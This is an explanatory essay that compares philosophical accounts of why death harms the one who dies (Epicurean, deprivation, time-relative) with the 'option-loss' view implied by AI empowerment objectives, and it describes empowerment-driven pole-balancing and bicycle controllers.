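# Why death harms the one who dies, in philosophy and in AI objectives that count options

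## The question and the answers compared

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about the harm thesis, the claim that death is at least sometimes bad for the one who dies. Epicurus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth and third centuries BC, rejected it. Its defenders mostly argue that death is bad because of what the person loses, such as the good years that a woman who dies at thirty would otherwise have had. Formulas that artificial intelligence researchers have developed since 2005 imply a different answer. They score a situation by the options it leaves open to an agent, and a dead agent gets the lowest possible score because it can no longer affect what happens.

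The harm thesis is that death is bad "at least sometimes" for the one who dies, so someone who accepts it can still hold that death is a relief for a patient whose remaining weeks would contain only pain. A defender therefore has to explain how death can be bad for a person at all, and what makes one death worse than another for the person who dies.

### What the harm thesis covers

The harm thesis concerns the value of a death for the person who died. A death can also orphan children, end a friendship or leave a town without its only doctor, but these harms to other people don't bear on the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the idea of value for someone with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a good thing but is not good *for* the painting.

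Whether killing is wrong is also a separate question from whether death harms the one who dies, though people often confuse them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, describes a man who has at most one day to live and will spend it lying in bed. Death would take very little from him, but killing him still seems seriously wrong, which McMahan attributes to a failure to respect him as an autonomous person. A fatal lightning strike, by contrast, can cause a great loss without anyone doing wrong. Someone could therefore accept the Epicurean view and still condemn murder, as long as she bases the prohibition on something other than harm to the victim.

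The word "death" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) treats death as the loss of an organism's capacity to sustain itself, meaning its parts' ability to work together to renew what it consists of. A frozen embryo has stopped doing this but can start again once warmed, so on this account it is alive. Dying is the process that leads up to the loss, and it may take weeks and be painful. The event of death is the loss itself, and being dead is the person's condition from then on, unless something restores her life. Many philosophers think that a person who dies goes out of existence, and it is hard to see how something that does not exist can be in a condition. Jay Rosenberg avoids this puzzle by reading "Socrates is dead" as meaning, roughly, that Socrates died before now.

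Epicurus took pain to be bad in itself, so he could agree that a painful process of dying is bad for the person who goes through it. The dispute is about whether the event of death and the nonexistence that follows it are bad for that person. A death during sleep isolates this question because it involves no pain.

### Well-being and lifetime welfare

Whether death is bad for someone is a question about her well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for her rather than useful for getting something else. Money can raise a person's well-being, but only through what she does with it. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonist theories, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it is getting what one wants. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, which are more than pleasure or satisfied desire. The choice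 of theory matters for death because a person's desire can fail without her noticing, whereas a pain has to be felt. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to be happy, and the daughter, far away and out of contact, becomes miserable. A desire theorist can count that as a loss for the mother even if she never hears of it.

Something is intrinsically bad for a person if it is bad for her in itself, as a toothache is, and extrinsically bad if it is bad for her because of its connection with other things. Those who think a painless death harms people usually mean that it is extrinsically bad, so whether they are right depends largely on which connections count. Epicurus seems to have thought that an event is extrinsically bad for someone only if it makes her have something intrinsically bad. His opponents think an event can also be extrinsically bad for her because it keeps good things from her.

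Lifetime welfare is the sum of what is good and bad for a person over her whole life. An event can lower her welfare at the time but raise her lifetime welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death gives the example of a visit to the dentist. The drill hurts, and the patient would have had a better hour watching television, but the cavity would otherwise have ached for months, so the visit raises her lifetime welfare. A plain sum ignores the order in which things happen, and some philosophers think that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which declines, even when the totals match. The accounts of death that follow could allow for this by changing how they total a life, but a plain sum keeps the arithmetic easy.

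### Four accounts of death

Epicureans hold that death does not harm the one who dies, because the dead experience nothing or do not exist. On this view, a painless death does not harm even a happy young person.

The main opposing view, and according to McMahan now the most widely accepted one, is the deprivation account: death is bad for a person because, and to the extent that, it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had. Its simplest version is the life comparative account. This takes the life she actually had and her comparison life, the one she would have had if this death had not occurred, and subtracts one total from the other:

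$$\text{harm of the death} = W_{\text{comparison life}} - W_{\text{actual life}}$$

Here $W$ is lifetime welfare. If the result is negative, the death was good for her.

McMahan rejects this subtraction because it makes death worst for an individual who has only just begun to exist and so has the most future to lose. On his own version, the time-relative interest account, the more strongly the person at death is connected to herself at the time she would have enjoyed a lost good, the more that good counts. He calls these ties prudential unity relations. They include psychological connections (such as that between an experience and a later memory of it), overlapping chains of such connections, which he calls psychological continuity, and the bare continuity of consciousness. These relations make it rational for someone to have a special concern for her own future, and they normally weaken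 as that future gets more distant.

Certain AI objectives imply that death is bad only because it removes future options, a view that can be called the "option-loss account". On this account, as on a deprivation account, death is bad because of what it takes away. But the option-loss account treats the loss as a range of reachable outcomes, and the calculation does not include whether any of them would have been good for the person.

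### Counting options in bits

The option-loss account relies on a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't compared the rest of their lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that these preferences share an element of preparedness, in that it is better, other things equal, to be able to do more.

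Empowerment puts a number on this. It measures how far an agent's actions can determine what state comes about, and it counts only differences that the agent can perceive. In a world without chance, where each action has exactly one outcome, the formula is short:

$$\text{empowerment} = \log_2 N$$

$N$ is the number of different states the agent can reach within the horizon, the number of future steps that the calculation covers. If it can reach eight states, its empowerment is 3 bits, the equivalent of three independent yes-or-no choices. Sixteen states give 4 bits, because each doubling adds one. A single reachable state gives 0. (Where chance affects what happens, a more general quantity called channel capacity takes the place of the count.)

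Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. If it walks into a wall, it does not move. With a horizon of one step, an agent on open floor can end up on five different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, leaving three squares and about 1.6 bits. With walls on all four sides, all five actions have the same result and empowerment is 0. The formula counts distinct outcomes, so extra actions that lead to the same place add nothing. With a horizon of five steps, there are 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but on open floor they lead to only 61 squares, or about 5.9 bits. Empowerment measures only what the agent could bring about, so the agent does not have to go to any of those squares.

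Modellers usually represent death as an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. An agent in that state can only remain there, however long the horizon, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues write that, from the empowerment perspective, "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". They add that an agent which maximizes empowerment therefore has a natural drive to avoid death.

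An invented case shows how the four accounts differ in what they measure. A woman dies painlessly. If she had lived, she would have had two more decades, each worth 10 units of welfare. Her ties at death to her future self have strength 0.9 for the first decade and 0.5 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Just before she died, she could have reached eight states within the horizon.

| Account | Calculation | Badness of the death for her |
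|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | none | 0 |
| Life comparative account | 10 + 10 | 20 units of welfare |
| Time-relative interest account | (0.9 × 10) + (0.5 × 10) | 14 units of welfare |
| Option-loss account | log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 | 3 bits |

Multiplying each good by the strength of the ties is the simplest way to do the weighing, but McMahan claims only that the strength of an interest is a function of both quantities. The figure of 3 bits cannot be converted to the scale of the welfare figures. If both decades would have been twice as good, the harm would double on the two deprivation accounts but stay at 3 bits on the option-loss account. If she could have reached sixteen states instead of eight, the option-loss figure would rise to 4 bits, while the harm on the deprivation accounts would change only if the additional options would have made her life better.

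### A theory of value and a proxy

The option-loss account is a reading of formulas whose authors wrote them for other purposes. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a proxy, a simple quantity that stands in for something harder to calculate. They compare it to pain. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, without estimating its risk of dying, and over many such encounters this helps it survive. In empowerment, options stand in for preparedness, which in turn stands in for the organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. Salge and colleagues also hypothesize that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, though they concede that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

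In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) use a related measure as a safety objective, proposing that an AI system should aim to increase the power of the humans around it. Their measure counts goals, so a person who can choose between $k$ different goals and attain any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Where each goal is a single outcome, this agrees with the count of reachable states. Their proposal is closer to ethics than anything in Salge and colleagues' work. They call power "essential for wellbeing", and in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) they take inspiration from Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how people fare by what they are able to do and be. But power could be essential for well-being without being all of it, and neither paper argues that death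 is bad because of the loss of power. In the 2026 paper, they expect their metric to miss "some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power itself.

A theory of value has to explain correctly why something is good or bad. If death were bad only because it removes options, any two deaths that removed the same options would be equally bad, and one clear exception would count heavily against the theory. A proxy only needs to track what matters in the situations where people rely on it. Options and welfare do often rise together, as the examples of health and freedom suggest. A case in which they don't is therefore an objection to the option-loss account, but it doesn't affect Salge and colleagues' hypothesis about how organisms behave.

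This distinction, however, does not affect how a system that maximizes the formula behaves. The system acts as if the option-loss account were true, whatever its designers believe about death. Suppose its only objective is one woman's empowerment, and it must choose between an outcome in which she dies and one in which she lives on, awake and content, but so completely paralysed that nothing she does can affect anything. Both outcomes score 0 bits, so the system has no reason to choose the one in which she lives.

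Heitzig and Potham recommend a softer rule than full maximization, under which the system usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action. In the 2026 version, an action that scores one bit higher than another is $2^{\beta}$ times as likely to be chosen, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the system maximizes. It is twice as likely if $\beta$ is 1 and eight times as likely if $\beta$ is 3. This limits the damage from errors in the metric, but it keeps the same order of preference and leaves two outcomes with equal scores equally likely. Heitzig and Potham also mention using their metric as a constraint on a system that optimizes some other quantity, which could then break the tie in the woman's favour.

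## A painless death at twenty-five

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death uses an invented case to show how a painless death could still be bad for the person who dies. Hilda dies painlessly on 1 December 2008, at the age of 25. If she had not died then, she would have prospered for another 25 years and then suffered for five. The entry gives no figures, but suppose each good year would have been worth 8 units of welfare to Hilda and each bad year −4. The good years would have added 200 units and the bad years would have taken away 20, so her death left her 180 units worse off, if it makes sense to say that death can leave someone worse off, which Epicurus denied.

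### Epicurus's argument

In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus gives two reasons for thinking that death is nothing to us. First, good and evil require awareness, and death removes all awareness. Second, death does not concern the living, because it has not reached them, or the dead, because "when death is come, we are not". He concludes that fearing death is foolish, since it is groundless to be distressed beforehand by something that causes no distress when it arrives. He hoped that people who understood this would enjoy their mortal lives more and stop yearning for immortality.

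The claim about awareness fits the hedonism in the rest of the letter, where Epicurus makes pleasure the starting point of every choice and feeling the test of every good. By pleasure he means the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. He also writes that a wise person seeks the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as people choose the more pleasant food and not merely the larger portion. An Epicurean could use this remark to question the figure of 180 units, in which every further pleasant year adds to the total. But "not merely" allows that length may count for something, and the argument about awareness doesn't depend on whether it does.

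The letter leaves several steps unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fills them in roughly as follows:

1. Pleasant experiences are the only things that are intrinsically good for a person, and painful experiences are the only things that are intrinsically bad for her.
2. So only an experience can be intrinsically good or bad for her.
3. Her death is not an experience.
4. So her death is not intrinsically good or bad for her.
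5. Something is extrinsically good or bad for her only if it makes her have things that are intrinsically good or bad for her.
6. Her death does not make her have any experiences.
7. So her death is not extrinsically good or bad for her.
8. Something is good or bad for her only if it is intrinsically or extrinsically so.
9. So her death is neither good nor bad for her.

Statement 3 may look odd, because people do talk about experiencing death. The entry compares death to jogging, which a person can experience but which happens in the street and is not itself an experience. Statement 6 depends on Epicurus's claim that a person and her death never overlap in time. If "death" includes the process of dying, that claim is doubtful for someone who dies in pain, but Hilda felt nothing, so her case suits Epicurus well. The conclusion also implies that death is never good for the person who dies.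 An Epicurean therefore has to reject the entry's verdict on a second version of Hilda's story, in which dying at 25 is good for her.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, usually statement 1, which limits intrinsic goods and evils to experiences, or statement 5, which limits extrinsic ones to what an event brings about.

### Harms that nobody feels

Suppose Hilda was halfway through writing a novel and badly wanted to finish it when she died. If a desire theory of well-being is right, statement 1 is false, and her death can be bad for her because it leaves that desire unfulfilled, even though it causes her no experience.

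A hedonist will answer that an unfelt failure does no harm. In *Death* (1970), an essay that much of the modern debate starts from, Thomas Nagel points out that on this view, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but are polite to his face, suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. In a later version of the essay, Nagel adds that the hedonist gets the explanation backwards. Discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because being betrayed is bad, and their unhappiness would otherwise be hard to explain.

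The Epicurean can reply that the betrayed man, unlike a dead person, might have found out. Taylor Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* describes a case that John Martin Fischer designed to block this reply. The false friends have a man called White watch their victim and stop any word of the betrayal from reaching him. The victim now cannot find out, but the betrayal seems just as bad for him as before. This is a good reason to doubt that people can be harmed only by what they could come to feel.

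White's victim is still alive, however, and Martha Nussbaum has argued that this kind of difference matters. She was discussing another of Nagel's examples, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the intelligent adult he used to be. Nussbaum replied that the example persuades us at least partly because a damaged person is still there, and we naturally identify him with the former adult. Her point applies to any example of harm short of death, since the victim survives.

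Defenders of the harm thesis have therefore looked for harms that happen after someone has died. In later work, Nussbaum found it plausible that burning Virgil's *Aeneid* at his death, as he is said to have asked, would have changed the significance of his life. A convinced Epicurean will deny that this would have been bad for Virgil, and as Cyr says, neither side then seems able to persuade the other.

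Rejecting statement 5 requires less of the hedonist. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents suffering, even if it leads to no pleasure afterwards. If someone takes the same drug just before a joyful occasion and sleeps through it, this is bad for her because she misses the joy, even if she never regrets it. The Stanford entry uses these two cases to show that an event can be good or bad for someone because of what it keeps from her, a point it credits to Nagel. Statement 5 leaves this out, and hedonism gives no reason to do so, because anyone who values pleasure can count its loss as bad.

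Christopher Wareham, in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, prefers this reply over attacking hedonism, partly because it defeats the argument on Epicurus's own terms. The reply also allows people with very different views about what makes a life go well to accept the harm thesis.

The sedation cases show that statement 5 is false as a general principle, but the Epicurean can reply that Hilda's case is different. The sleeping guest exists during the party, while Hilda does not exist during the years she misses. This reply depends on a different principle, that nothing can be bad for a person unless she exists when it happens. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, stated it in *De Rerum Natura*, writing that if a man is to suffer grief and pain, "he must needs himself too exist at that time" (Cyril Bailey's translation). This principle is much harder to refute with examples,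 and it raises the question of when Hilda's loss occurs.

### Comparing two whole lives

Nagel, Warren Quinn and Fred Feldman were early defenders of what the Stanford entry calls comparativism, the view that an event harms a person if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been, and benefits her if it makes it better. The test applies to death in the same way as to any other event, such as a visit to the dentist.

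The test relies on welfare levels, which measure how well off someone is during a period. Her level is positive if her intrinsic goods in that period outweigh her intrinsic evils. It is 0 if she can have goods and evils but has neither, or has them in exact balance. Her levels over a whole life add up to her lifetime welfare. Comparativists who disagree about what goes into the total can still do the same subtraction. A hedonist, for example, will count pleasures, while a desire theorist will count satisfied desires.

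Suppose that Hilda's first 25 years were worth 150 units. Then:

$$W_{\text{comparison life}} = 150 + (25 \times 8) + (5 \times -4) = 330$$

$$W_{\text{actual life}} = 150$$

$$\text{harm of the death} = 330 - 150 = 180$$

The figure of 150 appears on both sides, so any other figure for her early life would give the same result. The five years of suffering make her death less bad than it would have been without them, but they don't come close to making it good. Each of those years would have to be worth −40 units before the harm fell to zero. (The case stipulates how Hilda's life would have continued. Choosing the comparison life for a real death is a further difficulty.)

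Comparing whole lives, even when the two lives differ only after 2008, avoids having to give death a value. Wareham discusses Harry Silverstein's objection that calling thirty more years better than death requires giving death a value, when Epicurus disputes that it has one. Even a value of zero would assume too much. Feldman answered that nobody has to value the period of being dead. Wareham illustrates this with a man called Hansel, whose actual life is worth 70 units and who would have had a life worth 100 if he had not died. Both totals count only what happens to Hansel while he is alive. Likewise, Hilda's actual total of 150 leaves out the thirty years after her death rather than counting them as zeros.

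This fits Nagel's view that death is bad because of the loss of life, not the condition of being dead. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking up, so the body's survival adds nothing on its own. Most people also wouldn't regard being frozen for a long time and then revived as a misfortune in itself, if they lost none of their conscious life. If we objected to being dead, Shakespeare would so far have suffered more of it than Proust, who died three centuries after him, but Nagel finds no such difference between them. He does say that Bach had more of the good of life than Schubert, because Bach lived longer.

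Comparativism does seem to find harms where there are none. Most people's lives would have been better if they had been geniuses, but we don't usually think that their ordinary intelligence harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. Your life is much worse than it would have been without the stroke, but the ticket holder's death doesn't seem to have harmed you. An Epicurean can say that Hilda's missing decades are like the genius or the jackpot, in that they would have been nice to have but their absence does no harm.

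Nagel replied that at some point a possibility must become too remote for missing it to count as a misfortune. Kai Draper similarly suggested that missing a good is harmless when the good was very improbable. Probability cannot be the whole explanation, because losing her gifts would surely harm a genius, however unlikely she was to have had them. Another proposal is that missing a good is harmful only when the good is important to have. Comparativists still need to say exactly which missed goods matter. But Hilda's lost years were not a remote possibility for a woman of 25, and it is hard to think of anything more important for her to have, so the objection gives little reason to think that losing them was harmless.

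### When is Hilda worse off?

It is easy to say when a toothache makes someone worse off, but harder to say when the loss of 180 units makes Hilda worse off. Before December 2008 she was alive and enjoying her life, and afterwards she no longer existed. Cyr, following Jens Johansson, turns this into an argument with two premises: anything bad for a person is bad for her at some time, and there is no time at which death is bad for the person who dies. It follows that death is not bad for her. Most replies try to identify a time at which it is.

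**Before she dies.** George Pitcher's view allows that Hilda was worse off while she was still alive. Suppose that in September 2008 she wants to finish her novel by the following summer. Pitcher would say that she is already worse off in September because she has a desire that her death in December will thwart. Her death can make this true without causing anything in September. David Velleman objects that how well off someone is now is a fact about the present, not about how the present relates to her future. Pitcher's view also needs a desire theory of well-being, since Hilda's experiences up to December are the same whether she dies then or lives on. And it has trouble with goods she had not yet thought of wanting, such as a friendship that would have begun when she was forty.

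Matthew McClure's *Death and Prudential Deprivation* also places the harm before death but does not rely on desires. On his principle, a future is bad for a person at a given moment if another future open to her then would contain more well-being. He treats dying as an empty future, worth 0. Just before Hilda died, a future worth 180 was open to her, so the empty one was bad for her at that moment. Oddly, this implies that even a wonderful future is bad for someone if a slightly better one is available. McClure accepts this and replies that badness comes in degrees. A more serious worry is that Hilda was content in her last moments. The principle shows that one of her possible futures was much worse than another, but it less clearly shows that she was worse off *then*. McClure thinks that a moment's value depends partly on the future it leads to, which is close to what Velleman denies.

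**At the moment of death.** Julian Lamont holds that a person incurs the harm when some event ensures that she will not get or keep a good that was otherwise available. Hilda's death may itself be that event, in which case she incurs the harm on 1 December 2008. According to the Stanford entry, this seems wrong for other harms. If someone catches flu on Monday and falls ill on Thursday, the infection makes her worse off on Thursday, even if it made the illness certain on Monday. Hilda's death made the whole loss of 180 units certain at once, but she would have received almost none of that welfare at the moment she died.

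**After she dies.** Neil Feit and Ben Bradley say that a person who dies is worse off during the time when she would have been enjoying the goods she lost. This matches the case of the guest who sleeps through the party. On this view, Hilda is worse off by 8 units a year from December 2008 to December 2033, then better off by 4 units a year for the next five years because she escapes the suffering. Her net loss is still 180 units.

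The timetable requires Hilda to have a welfare level of 0 during those thirty years, which raises two problems. The first is that she no longer exists. Some defenders of the view can reply that past people are just as real as present ones, so we can still refer to Hilda and truly say that she lacks joy. (Saying that she continues to exist as a corpse would not be enough, since the corpse might rot away long before 2033.) The second problem is that lacking joy is different from having a welfare level of 0. A bag of concrete lacks joy, but it has no welfare level at all. A living person can be at 0 for a while because she remains capable of having goods and evils, but Hilda no longer is. Someone could still enter a zero for her in the calculation, but that would be a bookkeeping choice that doesn't describe how she is faring.

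**At no definite time.** Nagel thinks we can say who suffered the loss, and when she lived, without being able to date the loss itself. He suggests treating time, for some purposes, as another kind of distance. Cyr illustrates this with a stolen bicycle. A thief can harm the owner while she is somewhere else, and perhaps an event can likewise harm a person from outside her lifetime. Lamont objected that this makes the harm an event that happens at no particular time. William Grey replied that the harm happens over a period with blurred edges, as the onset of baldness does. But even a blurred period has to fall before, at or after death. Grey chooses after, so he too has to explain how Hilda can be worse off when she no longer exists.

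**Timelessly.** The remaining option is to say that something can be bad for a person without making her worse off at any time. Johansson calls this view atemporalism, and it draws on a suggestion of Feldman's. Hilda's actual life contains less welfare than the life she would otherwise have had. If that is true, it is true at all times, just as 6 is always less than 7. In a footnote to the later version of his essay, Nagel observes that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, and asks when. The comparison is true even though the two men were never alive at the same time.

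The main objection to atemporalism is that it makes death an exception. Flu, toothache and a missed party all make someone worse off at some time, so why should death count as a harm if it never does? The atemporalist can reply that the victim survives the other harms, so her welfare level can be lower than it would have been, but after death she has no level to compare. This seems to be the comparativist's best answer, because the subtraction that gave 180 didn't require a welfare level for the years when Hilda was dead. But it won't persuade an Epicurean who is confident that every harm occurs at some time. Feldman's comparison with numbers shows only that there is a coherent alternative, not that the Epicurean is wrong.

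### The time before Hilda was born

Lucretius offers a different argument. He says we felt no distress when the Carthaginians attacked Rome, because we did not yet exist. The endless time before our birth is nothing to us, and he calls it a mirror of the time after our death. Cyr sets out the reasoning in three steps: nonexistence before birth is not bad for the person who later comes into existence; nonexistence after death is not relevantly different; so death is not bad for the one who dies.

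A defender of the deprivation account can agree with Lucretius if he is talking only about the condition of being dead. Lucretius also says that living longer does not shorten the time we will spend dead, and that a man who died yesterday will be dead for no less time than one who died months or years ago. Nagel makes a similar remark about Shakespeare and Proust, but he takes it as a reason to look for the badness of death in the life that the person lost.

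A stronger version of the argument uses the comparativists' own subtraction against them. Hilda died at 25 in 2008, so she was born around 1983. Suppose she had instead been born thirty years earlier and still died in 2008, with the same 25 good years and five bad ones added to her life. That life would also total 330 units. By the formula, then, her late birth deprived her of 180 units, exactly as many as her early death did, yet hardly anyone regards a late birth as a tragedy.

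Feldman is willing to accept this result. He suggests that we could try to regard late birth as bad too, rather than stop regarding early death as bad. Cyr finds it hard to believe that his own late birth was bad for him, and many people will share that reaction. But Feldman's position shows that the symmetry alone doesn't prove that neither early death nor late birth is bad, because the two could match by both being bad.

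Nagel originally replied that nobody can lose time before birth, because "anyone born substantially earlier than he was would have been someone else". A person's possible lives can branch in different directions, but they must all share the same beginning. So a woman born in 1953 would not have been Hilda, and Hilda's life cannot be compared with a longer one that started earlier. Fischer's counterexample is a fertilized egg that someone freezes and thaws many years later. The person who develops from it could apparently have been born much earlier if someone had thawed the egg sooner. If Nagel's explanation were right, she should think of her late birth much as others think of an early death, which is hard to believe.

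Nagel developed doubts of his own. In another footnote to the later version, he describes a fantasy, suggested by Robert Nozick, in which people grow from spores that have existed for ages. Someone finds a way to hatch the spores early, giving the people who emerge thousands of years of active life. A person who had hatched at the usual time might well regret the years she had missed, but Nagel thinks her regret would differ from how many people feel about death. He concludes that explaining the harm of death by lost possibilities misses something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, and that Lucretius's argument still needs an answer.

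Frederik Kaufman defends a modified version of Nagel's first reply. He distinguishes the "thin" person, which is whatever makes someone the individual she is (perhaps a brain or a soul), from the "thick" person, which includes her memories and character. The thin Hilda might have been born in 1953, but she would then have had a different childhood and different memories, and the thick Hilda who died in 2008 would never have existed. Living beyond 2008 would have added to the thick person who already existed. Kaufman holds that the thick person's losses are the ones that matter to us, so early death can be bad for her but late birth cannot.

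Kaufman's argument deals with the frozen egg, but it conflicts with some ordinary judgements about the past. Cyr gives the example of a child who receives a poor education. A good education might have made her a very different thick person, but we still think the poor education was bad for her. If we are right, a loss can matter even when avoiding it would have changed who she was in Kaufman's sense, and he needs another reason to set late birth aside.

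Derek Parfit's approach starts from the bias most people seem to have towards keeping their pains behind them and their pleasures ahead. If we take this bias for granted, it can explain why we mind death more than late birth, since only death takes away future goods. It is less satisfying as a defence of the harm thesis, partly because Parfit thought the bias was unfortunate. He argued that a person without it could take comfort, near the end of her life, in the pleasures she had already had. If we would be better off without the bias, it is weak evidence that death is worse for us than late birth.

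Anthony Brueckner and Fischer worried that the examples about pain would not carry over to death, which nobody experiences as bad, so they turned to pleasures. In their example, you wake up in a hospital that is testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure, followed by amnesia. A nurse isn't sure whether you took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow. Most of us would hope for tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer first concluded that death deprives us of something we care about, whereas nonexistence before birth deprives us of something we are indifferent to.

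A Lucretian can reply that this preference is common but irrational. Fischer and Brueckner later revised their view to say that death is bad because it deprives a person of later pleasures that it is *rational* for her to care about. Cyr, in *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, defends the revision against two objections from Johansson. One is that if Hilda had been born in 1953, it would have been rational for her to care about the pleasures she would have had in her early years. Fischer and Brueckner answer that we have to judge from her actual point in time, and from there those pleasures would lie in the past.

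Johansson's other objection concerns a man who has trained himself not to care about pain. Not being tortured is still good for him, so what is good for a person doesn't seem to depend on what he cares about. Cyr replies that the revised view depends on what it would be rational for the man to care about, and that it is rational for him to care about torture if he would mind it when it came. Duncan Purves then argued that this reply assumes too much. He took Cyr to be saying that if it is rational to care about something at one time, it is rational to care about it at any other time. That would make it rational for Hilda to care about pleasures she missed before she was born. Cyr denies the general claim, because someone who comes to like hoppy beer can rationally want one now even though it would not have been rational for him to want one years ago. Cyr's defence needs only a narrower principle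 about present and future events.

Cyr thinks that Fischer and Brueckner come closest to how people ordinarily think about death, and the hospital case makes their view attractive. But an early death and a late birth each take 180 units from Hilda's lifetime total, so on their view the simple subtraction cannot fully measure the harm. Their view also depends on the claim that it is rational to favour the future, which a follower of Lucretius has no obvious reason to accept.

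Frances Kamm emphasizes instead that we do not want our lives to be all over with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the fact that people have projects. Hilda could plan to finish a novel in 2009, but she could not plan anything for 1960. Her death interrupted what she was doing, which a late birth could not have done. This explains why early death is worse than late birth without relying on a preference for future pleasures, and it may be some of what Nagel felt was missing from his account. But the length of the past may still matter, since the encyclopedia suggests that most people who were going to die tomorrow would rather have a thousand glorious years behind them than fifty. If so, being born late may also be bad for a person, and Kamm's point supports the more modest claim that dying early is usually worse for her.

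### The same death counted in options

The empowerment formula that Salge and colleagues describe avoids both the timing puzzle and the problem about birth, because a modeller calculates empowerment for a particular moment. If Hilda could have reached eight states within the horizon on the morning she died, her empowerment that morning was 3 bits, and it is clear who had those options and when. A dead agent's empowerment of 0 means just that a single state is reachable, so nobody has to decide whether a dead woman can fare well or badly.

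The calculation also covers only future steps. If Hilda had been born thirty years earlier and had the same eight states open to her that morning, her empowerment would still have been 3 bits. Similarly, McClure's principle about better and worse futures has no alternatives to compare when the question is about birth, because many futures may be open at a given moment but only one past leads up to it.

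Both results follow from the formula, and neither is a reason to reject Epicurus's view. He could agree that Hilda had eight states open to her in the morning and only one by the evening, and still deny that the change was bad for her.

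## A machine for which death is the loss of every option

Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe a class of control problems in which the aim is to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible. Their example is a pole that a motor has to balance upright. If the motor does the wrong thing, or nothing, the result is what they call the "death" of the system, which they represent by an empowerment of zero. The pole is not literally alive, but their simulations show how an agent behaves when death is bad only because it leaves nothing to choose.

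### Swinging up a pole without a goal

The simulated pole is one metre long, weighs one kilogram and hangs from a motor at one end. The motor cannot lift the pole directly, because it supplies at most 5 newton-metres of torque (turning force), and holding the pole out horizontally takes nearly 10. The motor has to rock the pole back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, then keep it balanced there, where any small error will tip it over.

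Engineers usually get a controller to do this by giving it a cost function, a formula that penalizes every moment when the pole is not upright and still. Jung and colleagues didn't give theirs one. The controller knew the physics of the pole, and five times a second it went through the same steps:

1. It predicted the pole's next position and speed under each of five torques: two in each direction, and none at all.
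2. For each prediction, it calculated the empowerment over the following three actions, which allow 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sequences.
3. It applied the torque that led to the highest figure.

None of these steps includes the upright position as a goal, but the controller swung the pole up without detours and kept it balanced. When Jung and colleagues used a cost function to compute the fastest possible swing-up, the movement was nearly the same.

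The upright position scores highest because a small push has large effects there. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, whose later controller also balances poles by maximizing empowerment, point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024) that an agent can easily kick an upright pole in either direction, which gives it a wide choice of futures. When the pole hangs down, every push has to work against gravity, and the pole stays close to where it was.

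A hanging pole is not really dead, because it still has some empowerment and the controller can rescue it. A second simulation includes a permanent death. A rider keeps a bicycle upright at 10 kilometres an hour by shifting sideways or turning the handlebar. Once the bicycle leans by more than 12 degrees, the simulation counts it as fallen and no action makes any difference from then on, so its empowerment is exactly 0. The controller kept the bicycle going for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.

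In another experiment, the controller started with no model of the pole's physics and built one from experience, with a bonus for trying actions whose effects it could not yet predict. It settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that did have a cost function, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible positions and speeds. The comparison is uneven because RMAX used a cruder kind of model and had to learn the cost function as well. After learning, RMAX scored somewhat better on that cost function.

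The controller had some help in finding the upright position. For each task, Jung and colleagues chose the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted, and they set the amount of noise in the simulation by trial and error. In a third task, where a two-part robot swings itself up into a handstand, they supplied a ready-made balancing action that works only near the top. The result also depends on the strength of the motor. Salge and colleagues report a later simulation in which a controller with a more powerful motor left the pole hanging, because it could reach every relevant position from there. With a weak motor, the controller moves to the upright position only because it can do the most from there.

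### Channel capacity

When Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, they wanted a measure that would apply in the same way to very different agents, and their examples included money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. Their idea was to treat the world as a communication channel. An engineer can ask how much information a telephone line carries from one person to another. Klyubin and colleagues asked how much information an agent could send, through the world, from its own actions to its own later sensations. The maximum is called the channel capacity:

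$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)}\left[H(S) - H(S \mid A)\right]$$

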